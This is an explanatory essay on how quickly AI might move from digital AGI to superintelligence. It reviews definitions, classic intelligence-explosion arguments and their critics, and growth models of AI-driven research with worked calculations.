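# From digital AGI to superintelligence: how quick the transition could be and what could slow it

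## What do AGI, superintelligence and a quick transition mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence means a system that does such work far better than people can. Researchers call the period between the two the takeoff, and they study it because developing AI is itself intellectual work. If AI systems could do that work as well as people do, companies could use many copies to improve AI, and the improved systems might then be better at improving AI. Researchers disagree about how fast this would happen. Some expect a shortage of chips, data or physical experiments to slow it, or a political decision to stop it. Guesses range from months to decades, partly because people use the same words for different things.

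### AGI and superintelligence on one scale

There is no generally accepted definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, the company's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit is a poor measure of technical capability, since it also depends on customers and prices.

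*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report published in June and revised in November, defines both terms by performance. It uses AGI for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts in virtually every field of human activity, which rules out a program like AlphaGo that is superhuman only at the board game Go. In the report's example, tens of thousands of experts spend ten years on a single problem, and an ASI would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

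The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, because a large enough group with modern tools might first build an ASI and then give it the problem. In that case, no system could ever count as better than people. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, under which a system becomes an ASI only when adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the results. They rejected this test because people working with a powerful AI might keep improving the results long after the AI alone had outclassed every human organisation, which could set the bar very high.

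*Digital AGI* means an AI system that matches capable humans at essentially all the cognitive work people can do through a computer. It may or may not be able to do physical work. This starting point differs slightly from DeepMind's, which is AI that matches the median person. As in DeepMind's usage, *superintelligence* means AI that is far more capable than humans, including large organisations, across the board.

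Genewein and colleagues put AGI and ASI on one continuum, which they ground in a measure that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores an agent π by its performance over every task that a computer could in principle generate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in task μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the task. Each extra bit of complexity halves a task's weight. Nobody can compute the score, and Genewein and colleagues say they use it only to illustrate a scale with no special step at the human level. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, has the highest possible score, and AGI and ASI are regions lower on the scale. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts what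 groups of AI systems can do together.

The essay in Notes from the Circus argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities. In its view, commentators who compare language models first to preschoolers and then to high schoolers treat child development as movement along a single dimension. That seems a fair criticism of any claim that one system is "twice as intelligent" as another. It is a weaker objection to the idea of a quick transition, because takeoff speed is the calendar time between two events, and both events depend on which tasks a system can do. Measuring that time requires no unit of intelligence, but the definitions do require some agreement on what counts as "essentially all" tasks, which matters a good deal.

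### Why "digital" matters

A system could match a scientist at work done on a computer and still be unable to wire a laboratory. It could read the literature, design the experiment, write the control software, analyse the results and send instructions to a technician. But the technician would have to do the wiring, and would do it at human speed.

More of the work in AI research happens on computers than in most sciences, so digital AGI could change the pace of AI progress even if robots stayed clumsy. Genewein and colleagues leave robotics out of their report. But factories still have to make the chips, and construction crews have to build the data centres. Genewein and colleagues expect this to dampen any self-improvement, since no amount of thinking can make manufacturing arbitrarily fast.

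Public arguments about AI often confuse digital and physical ability. On 22 November 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a critic of such claims, replied that there was still no "level 5" self-driving, meaning a car that needs no human driver in any conditions. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The lack of such cars is evidence against the claim that AI has overtaken people at everything, but it is weak evidence against digital AGI, which could exist while every car still had a driver. LeCun's point about learning speed is a stronger objection to claims of digital AGI, because learning a new skill quickly is a cognitive ability that a digital AGI would need whenever a job or a piece of software changed.

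### How quick is quick?

Genewein and colleagues allow that the transition could take months or decades. A new chip factory takes years to build, so a transition of a few months would have to run mostly on chips that already existed, with nearly all of the gain coming from software. Over a few years, companies could add data centres and factories. Over decades, there would also be time for new institutions and robots, but the transition would hardly be quick.

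The length of the transition also depends on when one counts AGI as having arrived, because present systems are so uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, but describes it as bad at software engineering. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that the same model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. By the time the weakest important skill reaches human level, the strongest may be far beyond it. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be already superhuman at many tasks.

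The reported length of a takeoff depends on which definition of AGI it is measured from. Suppose AI matches people at most cognitive tasks in 2027, at essentially all of them in 2030, and becomes superintelligent in 2032. Two people who agree about the technology would report takeoffs of five years and two years if one counted from "most" and the other from "essentially all".

Definitions of superintelligence also vary. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on AI forecasts by thezvi, distinguishes a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research and perhaps little else, from a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. He is willing to call either one "superintelligence". Both could fall well short of DeepMind's standard, since a system that beats the best individual expert in every office job might not beat 20,000 experts with ten years to spend. A forecast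 of "superintelligence in 2027" may therefore refer to a system that Genewein and colleagues would place partway through the transition.

Genewein and colleagues allow that a single ASI could consist of millions of instances working in parallel. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would amount to superintelligence, even if no single copy were cleverer than a person. If that is right, the transition might need little more than enough chips, but it would also need better systems if the copies interfere with each other or all make the same mistakes. Such collectives are one of four routes to ASI in the DeepMind report, alongside further scaling, new kinds of algorithm, and AI that improves AI.

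### What goes into AI progress

AI developers combine researchers, data, algorithms and computing power. Researchers come up with ideas and test them. Models learn from data, which includes human text and images and, increasingly, the output of other models and simulations. Algorithms are the methods, such as the network's design and training procedure.

Computing power, or compute, has three uses. *Training compute* is used to train the final model. *Experimental compute* is used to test research ideas, often at a smaller scale, before a company commits to a large training run. *Inference compute* is used to run the finished model. Today that mostly means serving users, but once AI systems do research, inference compute will also determine how many artificial researchers can work at once and how fast each of them thinks. All three uses draw on the same stock of chips. If a company used all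 its chips to run a million artificial researchers, it would have none left for their experiments, a problem it doesn't have with human researchers because they don't run on chips.

The inputs can partly substitute for one another. A model that spends a lot of inference compute on a problem may produce an answer good enough to train its successor on, so developers can use compute to produce training data. Halving the computation an algorithm needs to reach a result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Economists of AI describe this second kind of substitution using *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, and *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

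Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three yearly factors. Hardware improves by about 1.5 times, investment in compute grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

The first two factors together make physical compute grow 3.75-fold a year. Effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, which they round to ten. At the unrounded rate, it doubles every three and a half months and grows about 127-fold in two years.

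The factors multiply, so we compare their contributions using logarithms. Algorithms account for about 45 per cent of the growth, investment for 38 per cent and hardware for 17 per cent. If investment stayed flat, effective compute would still grow 4.5 times a year. If artificial researchers made two years of algorithmic progress in one, the algorithm factor would rise from 3 to 9 and the total to about 34. This is the basic reason people who expect a quick takeoff focus so much on software.

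An elevenfold increase in effective compute does not imply an elevenfold increase in ability. Measured performance has tended to follow power laws, in which each proportional improvement requires multiplying compute by the same factor again, and Genewein and colleagues treat how scale translates into capability as an open question. The yearly factors are also estimates of a recent trend, and investment in particular cannot keep growing 2.5 times a year unless AI earns enough to pay for it.

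Economists measure how strongly an output responds to an input by its *elasticity*, the percentage by which the output changes when that input changes by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If a laboratory with 100 researchers hires one more and its research output rises by 0.4 per cent, its elasticity of output with respect to researchers is 0.4. If that elasticity stayed the same as the laboratory grew, doubling the staff would multiply output by 2^0.4, or about 1.3, and doubling output would take 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7, times as many researchers. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the staff would double output. Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about what this elasticity would be for a laboratory that suddenly had a huge AI staff and the same chips as before.

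### Where frontier systems stood in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Two days later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had developed it with Anthropic's Claude in about six weeks. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that proof-checking software has verified the proof, but that peer review lags far behind and people still set the research agenda.

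People disagree about whether current models are AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", but when asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived. Google DeepMind said only that it was close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. ARC Prize scored Astra at 62.7 per cent on its ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, but warned against reading even a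 perfect score as proof of AGI. No laboratory appears to have formally declared AGI, and neither AGI Society nor ARC Prize has confirmed it. Genewein and colleagues, in their November revision, still describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

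## Why might human-level AI be followed quickly by superintelligence?

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for a quick transition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

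Good's definition more or less implies every step of his argument except the explosion itself. A machine might improve on its own design only slightly, or need ten times as long for each improvement as for the one before, or spend most of its time waiting for chips. Good also started with a machine far above human level, which is already close to superintelligence, and left open how a system that merely matched people would get that far.

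### Later versions of the argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that people will build human-level AI, that they will soon extend it to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this AI will soon lead to superintelligence. He defined superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The step just past human level depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't make children more intelligent. A faithful simulation of a human brain might have the same problem, since a more accurate simulation would just be more like the original person. Machine learning, the method behind current AI systems, looks more extendible because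 developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

The step from there to superintelligence depends on a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, capability grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, capability levels off about 21 per cent above where it started. Chalmers regarded diminishing returns of this kind as perhaps the most serious obstacle within the technology itself. He still found the thesis plausible, partly because Alan Turing's fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person was enough to produce a computer rather than nothing of importance.

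In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad replied that Turing is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. It is also unclear whether the gap between Turing and an average person was small. Both points seem right. The example shows that large returns are possible, but it is weak evidence about the returns by the thirtieth generation of AI designers.

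Chalmers restated his argument in a form that avoids the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity. This version assumes only that some particular ability, such as programming, can be used to build systems with more of that ability, and that the abilities people care about increase with it. He left open whether a system that became superb at programming would also become superb at biology or diplomacy.

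None of this shows that the transition would be fast. Chalmers needed a separate premise, that advanced AI would run on hardware much faster than the brain, and he took "soon" to mean within decades. An older argument promised more. In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, as experienced by the researchers. Once the researchers are AI systems running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after takes six months. The total approaches four years:

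2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

The sum is correct, but the argument assumes that every step in making a faster chip, including building the factory, speeds up along with the thinking. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the argument.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, expressed the problem as a fraction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

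Optimisation power is the effort put into improving an AI system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain a unit of intelligence. At first people supply the effort. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes what he called the crossover point, after which the AI supplies most of it. Each improvement then also increases the effort available for the next. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall too. He concluded that the takeoff would probably last between minutes and a few years, though he didn't rule out a slower one.

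Bostrom's evidence that recalcitrance was falling was weak. He supposed that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant research effort, which would mean that progress was getting easier. But Thorstad points out that the productivity of semiconductor research fell about eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending vastly more on research. On those figures, recalcitrance was rising. Bostrom's fraction, research effort divided by recalcitrance, is still a convenient way to state the disagreement. AI researchers would increase the effort, harder problems would increase the recalcitrance, and the speed of the takeoff depends on which grows faster.

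### What digital minds could do that people cannot

Raising and training a human researcher takes more than twenty years and produces one researcher. A company that had trained one good AI researcher could make as many copies as its chips could run, each with everything the original had learned. Genewein and colleagues count this among several advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. More or faster chips can also make an AI system think faster. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and its operators can pause it, back it up or move it to a better computer.

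Copies can also learn from one another's experience. If a thousand human engineers each spend a month on a different problem, each learns mainly about one problem and has to read write-ups to learn about the rest. Copies of the same model can pool their records, and even the numerical corrections that training makes to a network, so that all of them benefit from what each has done. But Genewein and colleagues note that records of another agent's actions don't always contain enough information to teach good decisions, because an observer may not be able to tell what caused what.

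Large groups of AIs could communicate more directly than large groups of people. A human chief executive can't talk to 50,000 employees, so companies have layers of managers who lose detail each time they summarise what is happening. An AI chief executive could more or less talk to everyone directly. But human organisations are intelligent partly because their members know different things. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical models gains from working together, beyond getting through more work at once.

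These advantages matter for the speed of the transition because an AI no better than a competent human researcher would already have most of them.

### Four routes to superintelligence

Scaling, the most familiar of the four routes Genewein and colleagues describe, means continuing to train larger models on more data with more computing power. This has worked well for a decade, and it is the only route with enough history for forecasters to fit a curve. It is much less clear how much each further increase would improve the models. Chess programs improve when they can search more moves, but brute force alone fails even at chess, and much of the progress came from searching more cleverly.

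Another possibility is a new paradigm, such as a different network architecture or a method that learns from far less data. Genewein and colleagues distinguish this from extensions of present methods, such as models that keep learning after release. They expect some of those extensions to be needed to reach AGI. A new paradigm could make the transition very quick or could take decades to find, and forecasters have almost no evidence on which to base an estimate.

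Superintelligence might also come from a collective of human-level agents, such as a fully automated corporation or a market in which millions of agents buy and sell services. This could be among the quickest routes, since it might not require a new generation of models.

The remaining route is recursive improvement, which is closest to Good's argument. Genewein and colleagues divide it into three kinds. AI systems can write better code and design better chips. They can produce data, proofs and tools that make later systems more capable, much as AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess from the results of its own searches. They can also specialise, which saves resources that the group can spend on more agents and further specialisation. Weak versions already exist, since AI now helps to write research code. Nobody knows whether a stronger version would accelerate or slow to a stop.

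The routes can be pursued at the same time, and progress on one can help another. A collective of artificial researchers might discover a new paradigm, and a larger supply of chips would support a larger collective. The case for a quick transition therefore doesn't depend on any single route, although a shortage of chips would slow most of them at once.

### From 30,000 researchers to 30 million

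Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) uses an estimate by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to illustrate what a million-fold increase in effective compute might mean. The paper starts with 30,000 AI systems, each as good as a top human expert and thinking at 30 times human speed. After the increase, there would be 30 million systems thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would be better than the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one.

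Multiplying the number of systems by their speed gives the total amount of thinking:

30,000 × 30 = 900,000

30,000,000 × 120 = 3,600,000,000

The first group does as much thinking as 900,000 people working at the same time, and the second as much as 3.6 billion, a 4,000-fold increase. On this simple accounting, the remaining factor of 250 in the million-fold increase goes into making each system better. At 120 times human speed, a system does about four months of human thinking in a day.

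DeepMind's yardstick for superintelligence is a large group of experts working for ten years. If the group has 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of work. The 30,000 AI systems that Forethought starts with would do that much thinking in under three months, so they might already count as superintelligent on problems where only thinking time matters. But a superintelligence must excel in virtually every field, and these systems are experts in AI research.

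Several steps in this example are assumptions. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, effective compute takes about six years to grow a million-fold, so the transition is quick only if AI greatly speeds up that growth. The conversion from compute into copies, speed and quality is one researcher's estimate. "Three times the gap" between two experts assumes a scale of ability that nobody has defined. The example also leaves out experiments. If the number of chips stayed the same, 30 million researchers would each have a thousandth as much hardware for experiments as 30,000 did, although better algorithms would let them do more with it.

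### How wide is the human range?

A quick transition is more likely if the best experts are only slightly ahead of ordinary people on the full scale of possible ability. AI might then take decades to reach the human range and very little time to cross it. An ordinary person and Einstein have much the same kind of brain, and Yudkowsky has argued that people overestimate the gap between them because they mostly compare humans with other humans.

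Board games are evidence against a quick transition. The research group AI Impacts found that computers took about half a century to go from beginner to superhuman level at chess, and about three decades at Go. Progress was much faster in image recognition. On ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, AI Impacts estimates that it took about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

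AI has also crossed the range of human ability quickly in competition mathematics. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a benchmark called MATH in 2021. The best language models they tested solved about 7 per cent of its problems. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40 per cent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 per cent. Google's Minerva reached 50 per cent in June 2022. In September 2024 OpenAI reported about 95 per cent for its o1 model, on a sample of the problems. AI went from roughly the student's level to above the medallist's in little more than two years.

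That result probably overstates how fast AI would cross the range in general. The problems in MATH have short answers that a computer can check, so they are unusually good for training. Progress could be slower on work without quick, clear feedback. A test also can't measure how far ability could go beyond a perfect score.

How many years it takes to cross the range also depends on how fast the inputs grow. Suppose a program takes 50 years to cross it while its computing power grows 1.5-fold a year, roughly the long-run rate of hardware improvement. At today's elevenfold annual growth in effective compute, the same total increase would take a little over eight years. This comparison is only illustrative, because chess programmers improved their algorithms too, but it suggests that the long crossings in chess and Go are poor guides to how many years a crossing would take now. Eight years is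 still far from overnight, and AI would have to speed up its own development to make the crossing much shorter.

### Many small steps

Yudkowsky debated the speed of the takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could let one project improve its AI until it was far ahead of the rest of the world. He pointed to human evolution. Human brains resemble those of chimpanzees and are only three or four times as large, but only humans have been to the Moon. If a modest change in design made that much difference once, it might do so again. In 2013 he wrote that an intelligence explosion could last "months or years, or days or seconds", as quoted by Forethought.

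Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small innovations. Innovators also copy, buy and sell one another's ideas, so a single project would find it hard to pull far ahead. The record of deep learning supports his claim that most innovations are small. According to Genewein and colleagues, gains in algorithmic efficiency have come largely from many incremental changes, with only a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind current language models. But those small changes have tripled efficiency every year. Hanson also thought small innovations could still produce fast growth. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagined an economy of simulated human brains that doubled about every month.

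Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a related case in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anybody builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it. He also thought the comparison with chimpanzees was misleading. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so their failure to develop it is weak evidence of how much difference a small improvement in brains makes. AI companies, by contrast, try to make each generation of systems as useful as they can, so one would expect fewer sudden jumps in usefulness. A jump could still happen if one last missing skill made all the others usable.

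Christiano called his own view "slow takeoff", but it would be extraordinarily fast by any ordinary standard. He defined it as world economic output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy now grows by about 3 per cent a year and takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, which the world as a whole has never seen, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent.

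It is also mostly a claim about what happens before AI becomes superhuman. The definition sets no minimum time between digital AGI and superintelligence. If weaker systems had already automated much of AI research and the economy was booming, digital AGI might arrive while progress was accelerating, and superintelligence could follow within a year. People would still have had more warning than in Yudkowsky's picture.

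### Could rapid growth last long enough?

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence could then keep growing at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude. Many things grow very fast only for a while. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed. Thorstad thinks that anyone who predicts sustained acceleration needs unusually good evidence, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom supplied it.

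One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s the pharmaceutical industry produced more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Artificial researchers would face the same problem, since they too would run out of easy discoveries. The usual reply is that there would be far more researchers. Progress can speed up even as each discovery takes more work, provided that research effort grows faster than the difficulty. AI research could meet this condition because its advances can be used to create more researchers, whereas the pharmaceutical industry could not turn new drugs into more chemists.

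Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth at all, the whole process runs at most ten times as fast. Energy, materials and the laws of physics impose further limits. These limits are a strong argument against endless growth or a takeoff lasting only hours, but a weaker one against a takeoff of a year or two, because a tenfold speed-up would compress six years of progress into about seven months.

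Thorstad's evidence from performance is harder to interpret. Computing power has grown exponentially, but chess and Go ratings have risen only linearly, and he finds a similar pattern in weather prediction and protein folding. He concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. But chess ratings, or Elo scores, are already on a logarithmic scale. A 400-point lead gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one, whatever the two ratings are. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about ten every decade, so its progress is linear in rating but exponential in odds. Chalmers had already pointed out that for almost any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is a rescaled one on which it doesn't. A more useful test is whether AI can do particular tasks that large groups of experts can't.

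The speed of the transition also depends on how far beyond human ability superintelligence has to be. Thorstad argues against a burst of growth that would produce machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He accepts that falling research productivity may not severely threaten progress that goes only a short way beyond current knowledge. A system that outperforms large human organisations might need a much shorter burst than that, especially if much of the gain came from running more copies at higher speed. Nobody has measured how much cleverer each copy would have to be.

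## When does AI that improves AI speed up, and when does it fade out?

Bostrom's fraction puts research effort over the difficulty of making progress, but it gives no way to tell which of the two will grow faster. For that, researchers borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe growth when new ideas become harder to find. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

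Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the rate at which efficiency improves. A constant, omitted here, sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up research. It is at most 1, and usually lower, because people working at the same time duplicate work and have to coordinate. With λ = 0.6, doubling the staff makes research about 1.5 times as fast.

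The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see if we divide both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β

This is Bostrom's fraction again. If β is 0.5 and the staff stays the same size, each doubling of efficiency takes about 41 per cent longer than the last. Human laboratories avoid this slowdown by hiring. If their labour keeps doubling at regular intervals, efficiency settles into steady growth, with λ/β doublings of efficiency for every doubling of labour. That ratio is the *return to research*, r. Strictly, r is the number of doublings of efficiency gained from each doubling of cumulative research effort, but the two are equal when labour grows steadily.

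### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips. If better algorithms halve the computation an artificial researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. L then rises in proportion to A, so we can put A in place of L:

growth rate of A = A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and progress speeds up without any new chips or people. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate. Growth therefore accelerates only if r, the ratio λ/β, exceeds 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the artificial workforce, so r exceeds 1 when the doubled workforce produces the next doubling in less time than the last one took.

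The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this calculation describes an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence, because it counts researchers but ignores how clever each one is. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But the calculation is optimistic in assuming that more researchers can keep making progress with the same chips for their experiments.

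### Two worked cases

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time. Because the times shrink by a constant factor, they have a finite sum:

4 + 3.73 + 3.48 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.933) ≈ 60 months

On paper, efficiency doubles infinitely many times in about five years.

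With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.857, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes about 20 per cent longer than the one before. The tenth doubling takes about 20 months. Efficiency never stops rising, but its growth rate keeps falling.

The time needed for a given gain depends on r as follows:

| Gain in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 1.5 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
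| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 2.5 years | 3.3 years | 8.4 years |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 3.7 years | 6.7 years | 59 years |
| About a trillion-fold (40 doublings) | 4.7 years | 13 years | 2,100 years |

Accelerating growth reaches the first thousand-fold gain only ten months sooner than steady growth. So if superintelligence needs a fairly small gain in efficiency, it may not matter much whether r is slightly above or below 1. But if it needs a million-fold gain, an r of 0.7 rules out a quick transition through software alone.

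Fading growth could also look impressive at first. With r at 0.7, the first four doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 21 months and raise it 16-fold, compared with about sevenfold at the recent rate of about threefold a year. But the fifth doubling takes eight months, longer than the seven and a half months a doubling takes at the recent rate. Growing staffs and more chips have contributed to the recent rate, whereas this calculation holds the chips fixed.

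Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r as 1.2, the value in the accelerating case, but their range as 0.4 to 3.6.

### Why efficiency would not reach infinity

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes efficiency would really become infinite. The usual view is that the equation would fit for a while and then break down.

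One reason is that software efficiency has a physical limit. Forethought guesses, with large uncertainty, that efficiency could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude (a trillion-fold) before reaching it. With an r of 1.2, software would reach that limit in 4.7 years, and the final doubling would take about eight days. Progress would probably slow well before then, since λ and β are unlikely to stay constant as the easy improvements run out.

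The equation also leaves out the time needed to train a new model, which Forethought puts at about three months. In the accelerating case, the sixth doubling takes less time than that. Developers might still match this pace for a while if each new model was more than twice as efficient as the last, or if they could improve an existing model without retraining it. But they could not keep halving the interval between models forever.

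### How long one trip round the loop takes

Ord defines the *generation time* as the time between one improvement and the next one it makes possible. The Jones equation has no generation time because it treats progress as continuous, with every tiny gain starting to help immediately.

Models in which AI improves in discrete generations can give very different results from models in which it improves continuously. Suppose efficiency starts at 1 and each generation increases it by the square of its current value. Over five generations it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each generation takes six months, that is a three-million-fold gain in two and a half years, far faster than exponential growth. Yet efficiency is finite on every date, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period. Under the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², with t measured in generations,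 efficiency reaches infinity after six months.

Ord proves that when improvement comes in steps, efficiency heads towards infinity at a particular date only if two conditions hold. Generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, and the gains must add up without limit. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

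The gain per generation can be small. If infinitely many generations fit into two years, adding 1 to efficiency each time is enough to reach infinity. If each generation takes at least a day, no finite gain per generation is enough to reach infinity in a finite time. Yudkowsky's series of ever-shorter doublings, a version of which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, fits infinitely many generations into a finite time, and its gains add up to infinity.

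Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite at a finite date. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after that, and so on. After a year it has risen about 310-fold, but it remains finite on every later date. Among smooth equations, only a narrow range produces such growth. One is dA/dt = A log A, which makes A an exponential of an exponential. Ord argues that faster-than-exponential growth normally takes this form once generation times are taken into account.

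Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to fall to zero. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, might take decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software accounts for a small part of the system's capability, so he expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

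In the trajectory he finds plausible, automation first shortens the generation time, so the growth rate climbs. When the generation time can't get any shorter, growth continues at a fast but constant exponential rate and eventually levels off. If each generation doubles efficiency and the generation time falls from a year to a month, growth rises from twofold to about 4,000-fold a year and stays there until efficiency nears its limit.

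A quick transition doesn't need infinite growth, and Ord himself warns that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Adding up the feedback loops

The condition that r exceeds 1 assumes that AI does all the research and that its labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition that also covers research that people and AI systems do together.

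They draw the process as a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first helps to produce the second. Each arrow's strength is an elasticity. A loop starts at algorithmic efficiency and follows the arrows round to the rate at which efficiency improves, and its strength is the product of the elasticities along it. If the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, the result is self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips.

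The basic version has two loops. One runs directly from existing algorithms to the search for new ones, and in the Jones equation its strength is 1 − β. The other, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, runs from better algorithms to more capable AI and from more capable AI to faster research. If AI does all the research, and its effective labour rises by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in efficiency, the two worked cases give these totals:

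r = 1.2: 0.5 + (1 × 0.6) = 1.1

r = 0.7: 0.143 + (1 × 0.6) = 0.743

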